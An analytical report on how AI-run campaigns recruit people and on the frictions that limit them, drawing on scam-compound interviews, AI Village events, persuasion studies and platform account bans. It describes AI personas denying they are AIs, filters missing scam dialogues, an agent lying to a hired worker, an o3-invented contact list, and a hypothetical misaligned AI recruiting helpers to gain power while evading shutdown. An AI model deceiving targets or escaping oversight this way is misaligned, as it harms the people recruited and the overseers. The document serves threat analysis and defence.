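# Frictions that limit AI recruitment of people at campaign scale

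## How an AI campaign turns contacts into recruits

AI recruitment means an AI system, or people using one, getting humans to do things on its behalf, such as running an errand, installing a program, sending money or turning up at a park. Much of the concern is about volume, because a chatbot can hold many conversations at once and each costs very little. If one conversation in a thousand yields a person who does what the campaign asked, a million conversations will yield a thousand such people only if the millionth is as likely to work as the first, which is far from obvious. As a campaign grows, platforms ban its accounts, people warn each other, newspapers write about it, and the people most inclined to say yes may run out. On the other hand, recruits can bring in their friends.

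A *contact* is one approach by the campaign to one person, so approaching the same person twice counts as two contacts. A *recruit* is a person who carries out an action the campaign asked for; replying warmly or agreeing to act is not enough. A *friction* is anything that stops a contact from producing a recruit when it otherwise would have. The *susceptible pool* is everyone within reach who would become a recruit if the campaign approached them in its usual way. A campaign's *yield* is the expected number of recruits from a given number of contacts, and it is sublinear if it grows by a smaller factor than contacts do.

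Hardly anyone has measured AI recruitment directly. Most of the evidence comes from related activities, especially scams, and only partly applies to recruitment.

### Recruiters and recruits

Criminals and governments can use an AI model to talk to potential recruits. Humans pick the goal and the targets, and the model replaces the staff who would otherwise write the messages.

An AI agent (a model that can act through a browser, an email account or other software) may also need a person's help to finish a job for an ordinary customer. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes agents hiring people through freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, and *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) examines RentAHuman, a marketplace designed for agents to hire people. In one of Krook's scenarios, the customer sets a lawful objective and the agent commits a crime in pursuing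 it.

An AI system might also recruit people for aims that no human gave it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) warns that an AI system could gain a great deal of power by convincing people to act for it, however well its developers have otherwise isolated it. No such campaign is publicly known, so expectations about one have to rest on analogy. It would probably face a friction that a criminal's AI campaign does not, because the people running the misaligned system would shut it down if they discovered what it was doing.

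Recruits also differ in why they take part. Some work for pay, some have been deceived by the recruiter, and some are committed to the cause. These motives can overlap. Krook's "taskers", for example, take a fee and may have no idea that the errand serves a crime. A recruit's motive affects which frictions work. A news story about a scam might stop someone who was about to fall for it, but it will do little to deter a courier who never cared who was paying. Committed recruits may ignore warnings altogether, though there may not be many of them to find.

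A chatbot can encourage someone to act without recruiting them. Krook describes the English case *R v Chail* (2023), in which a man told a companion chatbot that he meant to kill the Queen, received approving replies, and later set out to kill her with a crossbow. The judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason. But Chail brought the plan to the chatbot, and no campaign had asked him for anything.

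### From message to action

A campaign loses people at every step between sending a message and getting something done. The table follows a million contacts through those steps. Its figures are invented and result in the one-in-a-thousand rate from the opening question.

| Stage | What can stop a contact here | People left |
|---|---|---|
| Approach | | 1,000,000 |
| Message delivered | Dead address, spam filter, banned account | 800,000 |
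| Reply | Habit of ignoring strangers, a warning already heard | 40,000 |
| Trust | Doubt, boredom, a friend's advice, the AI provider cutting off the campaign | 5,000 |
| Request accepted | Cost or risk of the action, moral objection | 2,000 |
| Action completed | Second thoughts, forgetting, a bank or platform stepping in | 1,000 |

The recruitment rate is the product of the share of contacts that gets through each stage: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.125 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.001. Halving any one of these shares therefore halves the number of recruits, whether the loss comes at the spam filter or at the last minute.

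A friction's effect on growth depends on whether it removes the same share of contacts at every campaign size. Dead addresses are probably about as common in the tenth million contacts as in the first, so they lower the yield by the same proportion at any size. Bans may take a growing share, because a larger campaign leaves more for a platform to notice. A friction that takes a growing share is scale-dependent. If bans let a campaign of ten million contacts get only 40% of its messages through, with everything else unchanged, it would end with 5,000 recruits instead of the 10,000 expected from scaling up a smaller campaign's results.

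A friction reduces recruitment only when it stops people who would otherwise have become recruits. A public warning that reaches only people who never answer strangers has no effect on recruitment, however many of them read it. The number of blocked messages or warned people is therefore a poor measure of how many recruits a campaign has lost.

### Inside a romance-baiting operation

In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts someone by text for weeks, then steers them into a fake cryptocurrency investment. The targets count here as deceived recruits because they carry out the action the scammer wants, though they are also its victims. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia and five victims. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them survivors of trafficking.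 The other 30 included team leaders, compound managers, money launderers and AI specialists.

The scam runs in phases that Gressel and colleagues call Hook, Line and Sinker. Hook is mass messaging and early sorting, Line is the long period of building trust, and Sinker is the push to invest. In one Myanmar division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff worked on Hook and Line, mostly following scripts and playbooks. The remaining 13% handled the Sinker, strategy, money laundering and technical work. The paper's abstract presents the 87% as the share of scam labour ready for automation, but a single division is weak evidence for such a general claim. Still, the insiders agreed that low-level workers did the chatting and senior people took over when real money was at stake.

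Human operators drop unpromising targets early because weeks of conversation take up a worker's time. In the first few conversations, they learn a target's age, job, city, family background and investment experience, and the team then decides whether to continue. They drop people who have little money, reply rarely, keep voicing doubts or never warm up. A model that can hold conversations at almost no cost would weaken the reason for this screening. The campaign could keep talking to people whom a human operator would abandon and get more recruits from the same contacts, although these extra conversations would presumably succeed less often than the ones operators now choose to continue.

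All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 until the interviews ended in 2025 reported using ChatGPT daily, mainly to polish messages, translate and draft replies. None described AI running the whole Line phase or the entire scam. The main barrier to further automation they named was cost, because forced labour was still cheaper than paying for model access.

Gressel and colleagues ran a seven-day trial to test whether an AI could build trust alone. Each participant texted two partners over WhatsApp, for at least 15 minutes a day with each, and believed both were human. One was a person from the first author's university with six hours of training. The other was an agent that used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for conversation, with software that added typing delays and small mistakes. Both followed an agenda drawn from scam playbooks, and on the last day both asked the participant to install a harmless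 app. Of the 22 participants, roughly ten (46%) complied with the AI's request and four (18%) with the human's. Participants also gave the AI higher overall trust scores (p = 0.007) and sent it 70% to 80% of their messages.

This striking result comes from a very small study, and a few people deciding differently would have changed the gap between the AI and human partners a good deal. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners a puzzle app, each with its own pretext, so some of the difference may come from the apps. The human partners were not experienced scammers, and Gressel and colleagues think real ones would do better. They also argue that their university volunteers were probably more digitally literate than typical targets, in which case the trial could understate the danger to others.

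The larger problem in applying this result to recruitment at scale is that the study involved no cold contact. Participants had signed up for a study about online relationships, were told to keep talking, and heard from partners who introduced themselves as part of the study team. Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore learned nothing about the fragile early moments when many real targets drop off. Even among these volunteers, 10 of the 32 people who enrolled withdrew, for reasons the researchers describe as unrelated to the study. The ten installations amount to about 31% of enrolments. Installing a harmless app is also a small favour compared with handing over savings.

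The same team tested whether safety filters would catch such conversations by running 250 generated week-long dialogues, covering Hook and Line, through three moderation tools. Ethics rules kept them from submitting real ones. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of the dialogues, Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 2.0% and Google's Perspective flagged 1.6%. Every flag was a mistake, so true detection was zero. OpenAI's tool, for example, labelled a friendly remark about someone's awkwardness as harassment. Llama Guard did flag 97.6% of a comparison set of tax scams, but those contain threats and urgency, while romance-baiting chats are mostly kind until late. The filters check one message at a time, so the test doesn't show what a platform or AI provider could learn from an account's behaviour over weeks.

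Asking the models directly whether they were AIs did not expose them either. The researchers put five versions of the question to three commercial models playing the persona, 20 times each, and the models stayed in character every time.

### AI agents that have enlisted people

In an early and often repeated case, GPT-4 delegated a CAPTCHA, the puzzle websites use to keep out bots, to a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit during a safety evaluation. According to *AI Finds A Way*, the researchers supplied the budget, a person operated the browser, and a researcher prompted the model throughout. Press reports nonetheless treated the case as a machine spontaneously hiring a human and lying to him. The case shows that a model, with a lot of human help, can get one paid person to do a small task.

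The AI Village, a project run by the organisation AI Digest, comes closer to a campaign. Several AI models each have a computer and internet access and work in public towards a shared goal. In 2025 four of them set out to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. Twenty-three people came to the event in San Francisco on June 18, according to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*. Humans helped throughout. The organisers told the models to stop looking for a venue and use a park, they provided a livestreamer, and a volunteer ran the evening.

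This campaign's recruitment rate can't be calculated because there is no count of the people contacted. The agents advertised mostly through public posts. They believed they had one contact list, with 93 names, but OpenAI's o3 model had made it up, and the other agents spent four days trying to find it. Sign-ups did not predict attendance. The form had eight genuine sign-ups two days before the event, and about 25 people attended, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025), a timeline written by a model.

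By contrast, more than 70 people signed up for a second event, in June 2026, but only 15 attended, about one in five, even though the agents had an experienced human organiser for a week and $1,000 to spend. Counting sign-ups as recruits would have overstated the result nearly fivefold. The attendance count comes from AI Digest's *Organise an event!* (2026), another machine-written summary.

The Village also shows that recruitment depends heavily on who receives the message. Before the 2025 event, Claude Opus 4 emailed two people who had already signed up and asked them to help run it, and both said yes. Later that year, the agents needed 126 participants for a survey, and one agent wrote personalised emails to more than 25 professors at leading American universities. AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment* gives the conversion rate as "essentially 0%". The survey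 ended with 39 responses. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* credits them to a large email campaign and a Twitter post, and says most of the email addresses were made up. Bans on LinkedIn, Reddit and Twitter kept Gemini 2.5 Pro from contributing to the recruitment.

These numbers are tiny and come from agents that often failed to complete web forms, so newer agents may well get further. The audience was also unusual, because some of the people who responded already followed the project. But the losses occurred at the points shown in the table, at delivery, at reply and between agreeing and acting.

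### Why a persuasion rate is not a recruitment rate

Experiments on AI persuasion have found effects far larger than one in a thousand. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk to British adults about real petitions for an average of about seven minutes. In one experiment, participants were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign than people who had chatted with an AI about something neutral, and in another they were 19.7 points more likely. Signing meant entering a real name and email address on a separate website, so the researchers measured an action rather than a stated intention.

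The 19.7% figure describes people who had already reached the end of a conversation, because everyone in the experiment had accepted payment, at about £12 an hour, to take part. Multiplying it by a million contacts would therefore overestimate the number of recruits. In the invented figures above, 5,000 people reach the request and 1,000 of them act, which is 20%. Those 1,000 recruits are only 0.1% of the million people contacted, a rate two hundred times lower even though the AI is equally persuasive, because most contacts never reach the request.

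Comparison with a control group isolates what the conversation added, which is the right measure for persuasion, but a campaign's recruits also include people who would have agreed without the conversation. There may be plenty of such people for a popular petition, but presumably almost none for moving stolen money.

The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the petition, so the conversations mostly got sympathisers to act. A campaign that relied on such people could do well at first and worse once it had reached most of them. Studies that measure only opinions are an even weaker guide to recruitment. Hackenburg and colleagues found no significant correlation across experimental conditions between attitude change and the number of signatures. Packing the conversation with facts about the issue was among the best ways to change minds but the worst of eight strategies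 for getting signatures.

In a related experiment, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with professional fundraisers. They gave participants a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Conversations with the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence over the control group, and conversations with the fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. A recruiter therefore cannot count on a single good conversation to keep people working for months, though one quick favour doesn't require a lasting effect.

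Both teams suspect that getting people to engage in the first place may limit recruitment more than persuading them once they do. Greater persuasiveness still helps. If an AI converts three times as many of the people who hear it out, and the other stages hold steady, it gets three times as many recruits, whether it contacts ten thousand people or ten million. But the yield per contact still falls by the same proportion as the campaign grows. Greater persuasiveness may also enlarge the pool of susceptible people, so that it takes longer to run out.

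## What it means for yield to be sublinear

Suppose a campaign can reach a million people and gets an average of one recruit per thousand contacts. Ten thousand contacts would produce 10 recruits, and contacting everyone once would produce 1,000. Its yield is linear because multiplying the number of contacts by any amount multiplies the number of recruits by the same amount. Real recruitment is unlikely to be exactly linear, but the example makes it easy to see what each friction changes.

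Y(n) is the yield after n contacts. A message that a spam filter deletes still counts as a contact. The *average yield*, Y(n)/n, is the number of recruits per contact so far, while the *marginal yield*, Y′(n), is the number gained from one more contact. In the linear campaign both are always 0.001. The *elasticity*, nY′(n)/Y(n), is the marginal yield divided by the average yield, which is roughly the percentage increase in recruits when contacts rise by 1%. Yield is locally linear where elasticity equals 1, superlinear where it is higher and sublinear where it is lower.

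Now suppose that yield is proportional to n^0.7. The marginal yield is 0.7 times the average yield, so the elasticity is 0.7 at every size. Ten times as many contacts produce about five times as many recruits (10^0.7 ≈ 5). If this campaign also gets 10 recruits from its first 10,000 contacts, it will get about 50 from 100,000 and 251 from a million. At a million contacts, it has needed about 4,000 contacts per recruit on average, and the next recruit will take about 5,700.

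A campaign's marginal yield can fall without the campaign being sublinear. Suppose the first 10,000 contacts produce 5 recruits, the next 10,000 produce 20, and the 10,000 after that produce 15. The third batch produces fewer recruits than the second, but more than the average of 12.5 for the first two, so the campaign's overall number of recruits per contact rises.

### Lowering the line and bending it

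A spam filter that blocks 30% of messages whatever the size of the campaign causes a *fixed loss*. The linear campaign then gets 0.7 recruits per thousand contacts instead of one, or 7 recruits from 10,000 contacts and 700 from a million. Recruits still grow in proportion to contacts. The factor of 0.7 appears in both the marginal and the average yield, so it cancels out of the elasticity.

Yield is sublinear when friction stops a larger share of contacts in larger campaigns. If L(n) is the share of contacts lost in a campaign of n contacts, then yield is Y(n) = 0.001 × n × (1 − L(n)), and its elasticity is 1 − nL′(n)/(1 − L(n)). The elasticity is 1 if L is constant and below 1 if L rises with n. For example, if bans stop 10% of contacts in a campaign of 10,000, 30% in a campaign of 100,000 and 50% in a campaign of a million, the campaigns get 9, 70 and 500 recruits.

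At 100,000 contacts, the spam filter and the bans reduce recruitment by the same amount, so results from a campaign of that size alone can't show which kind of friction it faced. For the same reason, a platform's announcement that it blocks 30% of a campaign's messages is no evidence about the shape of the curve. A bend in the curve also doesn't show that a friction is severe. A fixed loss of 99% would keep the curve straight but leave the million-contact campaign with 10 recruits, compared with 500 under the bans. If the share lost to bans settled at 50%, recruits would again grow in proportion to contacts, at half the original rate.

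### Campaigns that someone can end

Some frictions end the whole campaign. Police might arrest the operators, or a company might shut down the system the campaign depends on. Suppose each contact carries a 1 in 50,000 chance of ending the campaign. The campaign then makes at most 50,000 contacts on average, however many it had planned. At one recruit per thousand contacts, its expected number of recruits never exceeds 50.

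A campaign that plans n contacts can expect 50 × (1 − (1 − 1/50,000)^n) recruits, which is about 9 for 10,000 planned contacts, 43 for 100,000 and 50 for a million. The expected number of recruits per contact actually made stays the same, so yield is sublinear only when n counts planned contacts.

The ceiling of 50 recruits is an average, so individual campaigns can exceed it. About 18% of campaigns would end before their 10,000th contact, while nearly 14% would get past 100,000 contacts, by which point each would have about 100 recruits. Defenders facing many such campaigns should therefore expect a few large ones.

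This assumes that a shutdown ends the campaign permanently. If the operators can restart with almost no effort, each restart brings another 50 recruits on average, and yield is roughly linear again. If rebuilding instead takes as much effort as making 10,000 contacts, the campaign gets 50 recruits for every 60,000 contacts' worth of effort, or 0.83 per thousand, so shutdowns reduce yield by a fixed proportion. Both results assume that the campaign recovers fully each time. If every restart halved its recruitment rate, the average total over all restarts would never exceed 100.

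Police action against DDoS-for-hire sites, which customers pay to flood a website or home connection with traffic, gives some idea of how hard restarting is. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied the seizure of 49 web domains in December 2022 and another 13 in May 2023. More than half of the sites in the first group came back, after a median of one day, and every site in the second group did, after a median of two days. But the new domains drew 80% to 90% fewer visitors than the old ones, and some operators left the business. The seizures affected the worldwide volume of attacks for about six weeks at most.

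So these operators could restart quickly, but not with the same audience. A recruitment campaign might recover better because it contacts people itself instead of waiting for customers to find its new address, though it would probably lose many ongoing conversations. A misaligned AI system might not recover at all once its developers shut it down.

### Contacts, money and time

A campaign's yield can be linear in the number of people it contacts but sublinear in the money it spends. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of persuading American voters with a chatbot. A conversation cost about $2.39 through Prolific, a site where people take part in studies for pay, and $2.64 through Meta advertisements that offered people $1 to chat. The researchers assumed that either kind of conversation would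 persuade 5% of people, so each persuaded voter would cost $48 on Prolific and $53 on Meta. But Prolific had only about 110,000 active users in the United States, enough for about 5,500 persuaded voters. A campaign that had reached all of them and moved to Meta would pay more for each additional voter, even if its conversations were as persuasive as before.

Chen and colleagues project the results of a small chatbot campaign to a national one. Of the 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, 73 sent the chatbot at least two messages. The researchers scale this up to 130 million adults and get 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 votes. These voters would have changed their opinions, which is much less than recruits do. The researchers suggest the projection may be an upper bound, because people may respond more readily to advertisements from a university. It also assumes that the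 response rate holds for an audience nearly 16,000 times larger, which a scale-dependent friction would prevent.

Set-up costs have the opposite effect, making recruitment grow faster than spending. Suppose a campaign costs $10,000 to build, each contact costs one cent, and one contact in 1,000 produces a recruit. Then 10 recruits cost $10,100 and 1,000 recruits cost $20,000. Roughly doubling the budget buys a hundred times as many recruits, although the yield per contact stays the same.

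Military recruiters have much better data on how recruitment responds to resources. *Determining Optimal Levels of Advertising and Recruiting Resources*, a chapter on recruiting for the American armed forces, collects estimates from studies dated 1979 to 2001. The average elasticity of well-qualified enlistments with respect to the number of recruiters is 0.55, so 10% more recruiters bring in about 5.5% more well-qualified recruits. The average for a service's own advertising is only 0.11, but an input with a low elasticity can still be cost-effective. One of the studies put the elasticity of Navy advertising at about 0.05, and advertising was still cost-effective compared with hiring recruiters because the Navy spent so little on it.

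Using 0.55 to forecast AI recruitment would be a mistake. The individual estimates for recruiters range from 0.09 to 1.65, excluding one negative result. They measure the effect of adding recruiters, not contacts, while pay, quotas and other conditions stay the same. Human recruiters work harder when their quotas are harder to meet, so adding colleagues may lead each of them to work a little less hard. Software would not obviously have this problem.

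The same chapter describes Dertouzos and Garber's argument for an S-shaped curve, in which advertising has no effect below some minimum level, then brings in recruits at an increasing rate, then at a decreasing rate, until more advertising brings in no more recruits. They found this pattern in their estimates for television, radio and magazines, but they had imposed an S-shaped formula on the data, which makes the fit weaker evidence for the curve. If AI recruitment worked this way, a small pilot could wrongly suggest that a large campaign would fail, and a medium-sized pilot could overstate how well it would do.

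Timing can also distort estimates of yield. A campaign that doubles its messages per day will get twice as many recruits per day without any contact becoming more productive. Recruits may take weeks to act, as the targets of romance-baiting scams do. Suppose the linear campaign made 100,000 contacts last month and 900,000 this week, and people take a month to act. Its yield will seem to have collapsed because it will have only 100 recruits from a million contacts, with another 900 still to come.

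Whether yield looks sublinear also depends on whether an analyst counts the messages a campaign attempts or those it delivers. If bans block half of a campaign's one million messages, the 500,000 delivered still produce one recruit per thousand, or 500 recruits. A graph of recruits against delivered messages would therefore be a straight line and would hide the bans. That graph can show whether people are becoming harder to recruit, but the analyst has to count attempts to find out whether a bigger campaign gets proportionally more recruits.

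### How many recruits are enough

A sublinear campaign can still be dangerous, because the harm depends on how many recruits a plan needs. If the plan needs one courier, the linear campaign has a 95% chance of finding at least one within 3,000 contacts, so the yield at a million contacts doesn't matter.

The table gives the contacts each version of the running example has to plan for before its *expected* recruits reach a given number.

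| Campaign | 10 recruits | 40 recruits | 500 recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10,000 | 40,000 | 500,000 |
| 30% of messages blocked | 14,300 | 57,100 | 714,000 |
| Yield proportional to n^0.7 | 10,000 | 72,500 | 2.7 million |
| 1 in 50,000 chance of ending, no restart | 11,200 | 80,500 | Never |

The fixed loss is the most troublesome of these frictions for a plan that needs 10 people, even though yield stays linear. The other two matter far more for a plan that needs 500. The n^0.7 campaign would need 2.7 million contacts to recruit that many, but only a million people are within reach, so it would have to approach many of them repeatedly. The campaign that can be ended will not recruit 500 people on average, however many contacts it plans.

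A plan may also need its recruits to act at the same time. Fifty people who each do one errand at different times over a year are no use to someone who needs fifty people in one place on Saturday. Yield counts everyone who has ever acted, so it can overstate how many are still willing to help.

### Curves that bend for other reasons

A campaign that contacts its best prospects first will have sublinear yield even if no friction reduces its recruitment. Suppose that 100,000 of the million people are promising and produce 5.5 recruits per thousand contacts, while the other 900,000 produce 0.5 per thousand. Contacting people in random order still gives one recruit per thousand. Starting with the promising group gives 550 recruits from the first 100,000 contacts and 1,000 from the full million, so ten times the contacts produce less than twice the recruits. The yield per contact falls because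 the early contacts were so productive, and the sorted campaign stays ahead of the random one until both reach 1,000 recruits at the end.

Sorting works only if the campaign can tell in advance who is promising. In phishing, a related setting, susceptibility varies with some visible traits. In *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), a company sent eight simulated phishing emails to each of 14,733 employees over 15 months. Employees aged 18 and 19 were much more likely than other age groups to fall for them. People whose jobs revolved around one specialised program were also more likely to fall for them, but to a lesser extent. The same people may not be more likely to agree to run errands for a stranger.

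The experiment is more useful for thinking about repeat contacts. Employees took a dangerous action, such as entering a password on the fake site, in response to 4.14% of the emails, and 25.43% of employees did so at least once over the eight emails. Eight emails therefore caught about six times as many different people as a typical single email. Some shortfall from eight times is unavoidable, because a person who has already fallen for one email can't be a new victim of the next. If every employee had faced the same independent 4.14% chance each time, about 29% would have been caught, which is only slightly more than the actual 25.43%.

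In the running example, the yield of a second round of contacts depends on why only one person in a thousand says yes. If everyone has the same small chance each time, the second round will bring in another 999 recruits. If 1,000 people were always going to agree and the rest never will, it will bring in none. The first round looks the same in both cases. The phishing results are much closer to the case of equal chances, but the eight emails used different pretexts, and a new pretext may catch someone who ignored the last one. Sending the same request again would probably do worse. Most of the employees also saw warnings on the emails, and all of them knew the company might run such exercises.

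Yield can be superlinear when a campaign improves its messages. Suppose a campaign gets 0.5 recruits per thousand from its first 100,000 contacts while it tests different messages, then 1.5 per thousand from the next 900,000 after it finds a good one. It has 50 recruits after 100,000 contacts and 1,400 after a million, so ten times the contacts produce 28 times the recruits. Eventually the messages stop improving, and each further contact adds the same 0.0015 recruits.

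Choosing the right message can raise the response rate a lot. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, reports on ten simulated phishing campaigns sent to more than 19,500 employees of a healthcare organisation over eight months. According to UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams*, only 1.82% of recipients clicked on a link to update their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on a link about a supposed change to the vacation policy. A recruiter has less freedom than the researchers because it must eventually ask for the action it wants, and a better opening line doesn't make that action less risky or unpleasant.

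Learning can also hide a scale-dependent friction. If a campaign's messages become twice as effective while bans cut the share delivered by half, its recruits per contact stay the same and yield looks linear, even though the campaign would have recruited twice as many people without the bans. Detecting that loss requires comparing small and large campaigns that use the same messages on similar people.

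## Account bans and detection by platforms

A campaign that loses an account to a ban can usually open another. Bans therefore make recruitment more expensive, but unless accounts get harder to replace as the campaign grows, bans don't stop the number of recruits from growing in proportion to the campaign's size.

### What platforms can see

WhatsApp bans a great many accounts even though its encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message. *Stopping Abuse* (2019), the company's white paper on bulk messaging, describes three points at which it looks for abuse. At registration, WhatsApp knows the phone number, mobile carrier and internet address, so it can check whether someone recently misused a similar number or the same computer network. Once the account is active, WhatsApp sees how fast it sends messages, how many groups it creates and whether the people it writes to have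 it in their contacts. Finally, recipients can block or report a stranger, though they may not.

According to figures that are now old, WhatsApp had 1.5 billion users and was banning over two million accounts a month for bulk or automated messaging. About 20% of the bans came at registration, and over 75% were of accounts that no user had recently reported. A platform can therefore ban accounts without a complaint and without reading their messages. A more persuasive model doesn't help an AI recruitment campaign avoid this kind of detection. For example, WhatsApp automatically bans an account that registers and five minutes later tries to send 100 messages in 15 seconds.

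Platforms can also look at how accounts connect to one another. *Identity Amortization* (Maleki, Sainz and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of detection methods that rely on fake accounts having few trusted connections to real people.

A platform that finds a suspicious account can remove it, restrict it, or act against the whole network it belongs to. Removal ends the account's conversations and prevents it from contacting more people. Restrictions leave the account open but slow it down or make its approaches less convincing. For example, WhatsApp limits message forwarding and group creation. In 2026 it was also adding warnings to suspicious first messages, showing users the age of unknown accounts, and hiding profile photos in risky conversations, according to NDTV's *WhatsApp Banned 9,400-Plus Accounts In 12 Weeks Over Digital Arrest Fraud*.

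Suppose a platform lets each account approach ten strangers a day. A campaign with 100 accounts would need 1,000 days to make a million contacts, and one with 10,000 accounts would need ten days. The limit forces the campaign to wait or buy more accounts, but a large campaign still gets as many recruits per contact as a small one. Removing whole networks of accounts threatens large campaigns more, because a platform that discovers one account can then remove all the others.

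### What it costs to replace accounts

If an account costs *a* and makes *k* contacts before the platform removes it, and each contact yields *p* recruits on average, the account cost per recruit is *a*/(*kp*).

If a WhatsApp account costs $1.02 and makes 100 contacts before WhatsApp bans it, and one contact in 1,000 produces a recruit, a campaign needs ten accounts per recruit on average, which cost $10.20. If WhatsApp bans each account after 10 contacts instead, the campaign needs 100 accounts per recruit, which cost $102.

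Banning accounts ten times sooner makes each recruit ten times as expensive. But if *a*, *k* and *p* stay the same at every campaign size, bans don't make recruits more expensive as the campaign grows. The thousandth recruit costs $102, the same as the tenth.

Whether $102 deters anyone depends on what a recruit is worth. Umeh (2026) reports in *Nigeria, Ghana in spotlight as Meta removes 3.7m accounts in scam crackdown* that during an operation against West African scam networks in October 2026, authorities identified 89 people who had allegedly lost about $8.3 million between them, or roughly $93,000 each. These victims may have lost more than most, but $102 would hardly deter a scammer who expected anything close to that. Accounts alone would cost $93,000 per recruit only if the platform banned about 99 in every 100 before they contacted anyone, and the remaining one after a single message.

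By contrast, someone who would pay at most $20 for an errand needs at least 51 contacts from each account. WhatsApp similarly argues that quick bans can make spamming for money cost more than it earns. It adds that people with political motives may have different goals. A recruiter who wants influence may therefore accept costs that a commercial spammer could not sustain.

Now suppose that accounts last half as long each time the campaign becomes ten times larger. The figures for *k* are invented.

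| Contacts | Contacts per account | Accounts needed | Spent on accounts | Recruits | Account cost per recruit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | $102 | 10 | $10.20 |
| 100,000 | 50 | 2,000 | $2,040 | 100 | $20.40 |
| 1,000,000 | 25 | 40,000 | $40,800 | 1,000 | $40.80 |

The largest campaign spends 400 times as much as the smallest but gets only 100 times as many recruits. The number of recruits grows in proportion to the number of contacts, but more slowly than spending. A rise in the price of accounts would have the same effect.

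When recruitment is slow, shorter account lifetimes can also reduce the number of recruits per contact. Suppose a target needs four weeks of conversation before agreeing to anything, and a ban ends the conversation. If the platform removes 1.8% of the campaign's accounts a day, about 60% survive the four weeks. If it removes 10% a day, only 5% do. If the removal rate rose with the size of the campaign, the number of recruits would therefore grow less than proportionally, even relative to the number of contacts. A campaign recruiting people for quick favours would lose much less.

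### Do accounts get more expensive?

Most platforms text a code to a phone number before they open an account, and a grey market sells access to numbers that can receive these codes. The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what vendors charge for this access on more than 500 platforms. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) analyses a year of the index's data, up to July 2025.

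The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for fake accounts. WhatsApp ($1.02) and Telegram ($0.89) accounts were consistently expensive, while X and Instagram accounts cost about $0.10 and TikTok and LinkedIn accounts $0.11. Prices varied more between countries than between these platforms. The average was $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers must show photo ID, but $0.26 in the United States, $0.10 in Britain and $0.08 in Russia.

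A verification doesn't always produce a working account. When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large vendor and over 90% of the time with another. If a vendor charges for failed attempts, a 21% success rate means each account costs nearly five times the listed price.

Elections offer some evidence on whether prices rise with demand. The Cambridge team studied eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections and found that prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp. They found no link between elections and prices for Facebook or Instagram. Their explanation is that Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to visible phone numbers, so anyone trying to influence a country's voters needs accounts registered there, whereas Facebook accounts can be registered anywhere.

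A 15% rise would take the cost per recruit in the first example from $10.20 to $11.73. This increase is small if demand surged, as the researchers think, but they infer the surge from the prices and don't know how many more accounts people bought. It is also the combined effect of every buyer in the market, so a single campaign might not move the price at all. Vendors keep millions of verifications in stock for Britain and the United States, across all platforms, while the largest campaign in the table needs 40,000 accounts. Stocks for one app in one country could be much smaller.

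Costs could rise more steeply for a campaign that expands beyond its first country. With 100 contacts per account and one recruit per thousand contacts, American accounts would cost an average of $2.60 per recruit and Japanese accounts $49.30. A campaign that starts where accounts are cheap will get fewer recruits for its money as it expands, as will one that contacts its best prospects first.

Creating accounts in bulk can lower the cost of each one if a single phone number can verify several. In a model by Maleki and colleagues, a number costs *K* and supports up to *m* accounts, and each account costs a further *c*. The total for *g* accounts is then *K* × ⌈*g*/*m*⌉ + *gc*, where the brackets mean rounding up, compared with *g*(*K* + *c*) if each account needs its own number. If a number costs $1 and supports five accounts, and each account costs another 10 cents, then one account costs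 $1.10 and five cost $1.50, or 30 cents each. Five hundred accounts also cost 30 cents each, so the discount helps a campaign get started but doesn't grow beyond the first five accounts.

Using published prices for phone verification, the researchers calculate that assuming one number per account overstates an attacker's costs by a factor of 1.6 to 4.3. They also cite a study of Google accounts in which 58% of the abusive accounts were tied to numbers that supported five or more accounts. Platforms can remove the savings from reusing numbers by capping how many accounts each number may verify, at no extra cost to an honest user with one account.

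Detection might also force campaigns to buy established accounts, which come with a history and followers. These sell in a separate market from the new registrations that *Science* priced. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (2024) examined 38,000 listings and found a median asking price of $298 for Instagram and $755 for TikTok. At $298 and 100 contacts per account, a recruit costs $2,980. If large campaigns needed established accounts while small ones could use new registrations, the cost per recruit would rise sharply with campaign size. It isn't known whether large campaigns need them, and established accounts might last long enough to offset some of their higher price.

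### Do accounts last less long?

Accounts would plausibly be banned sooner in a bigger campaign, because platforms learn from the accounts they catch and a bigger campaign gives them more examples. In WhatsApp's example, if its systems have been catching a type of account after 50 messages, a model trained on those accounts will catch similar ones much faster. If "much faster" meant after 10 messages, the account cost per recruit would rise from $20.40 to $102.

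A platform's detector learns from other campaigns as well as the one it is facing, so it may already recognize a small new campaign that behaves like last year's spammers. Accounts would then be short-lived in small and large campaigns alike, which would lower yield without making it sublinear in campaign size. WhatsApp gives no figures that would show whether accounts in larger campaigns are banned sooner.

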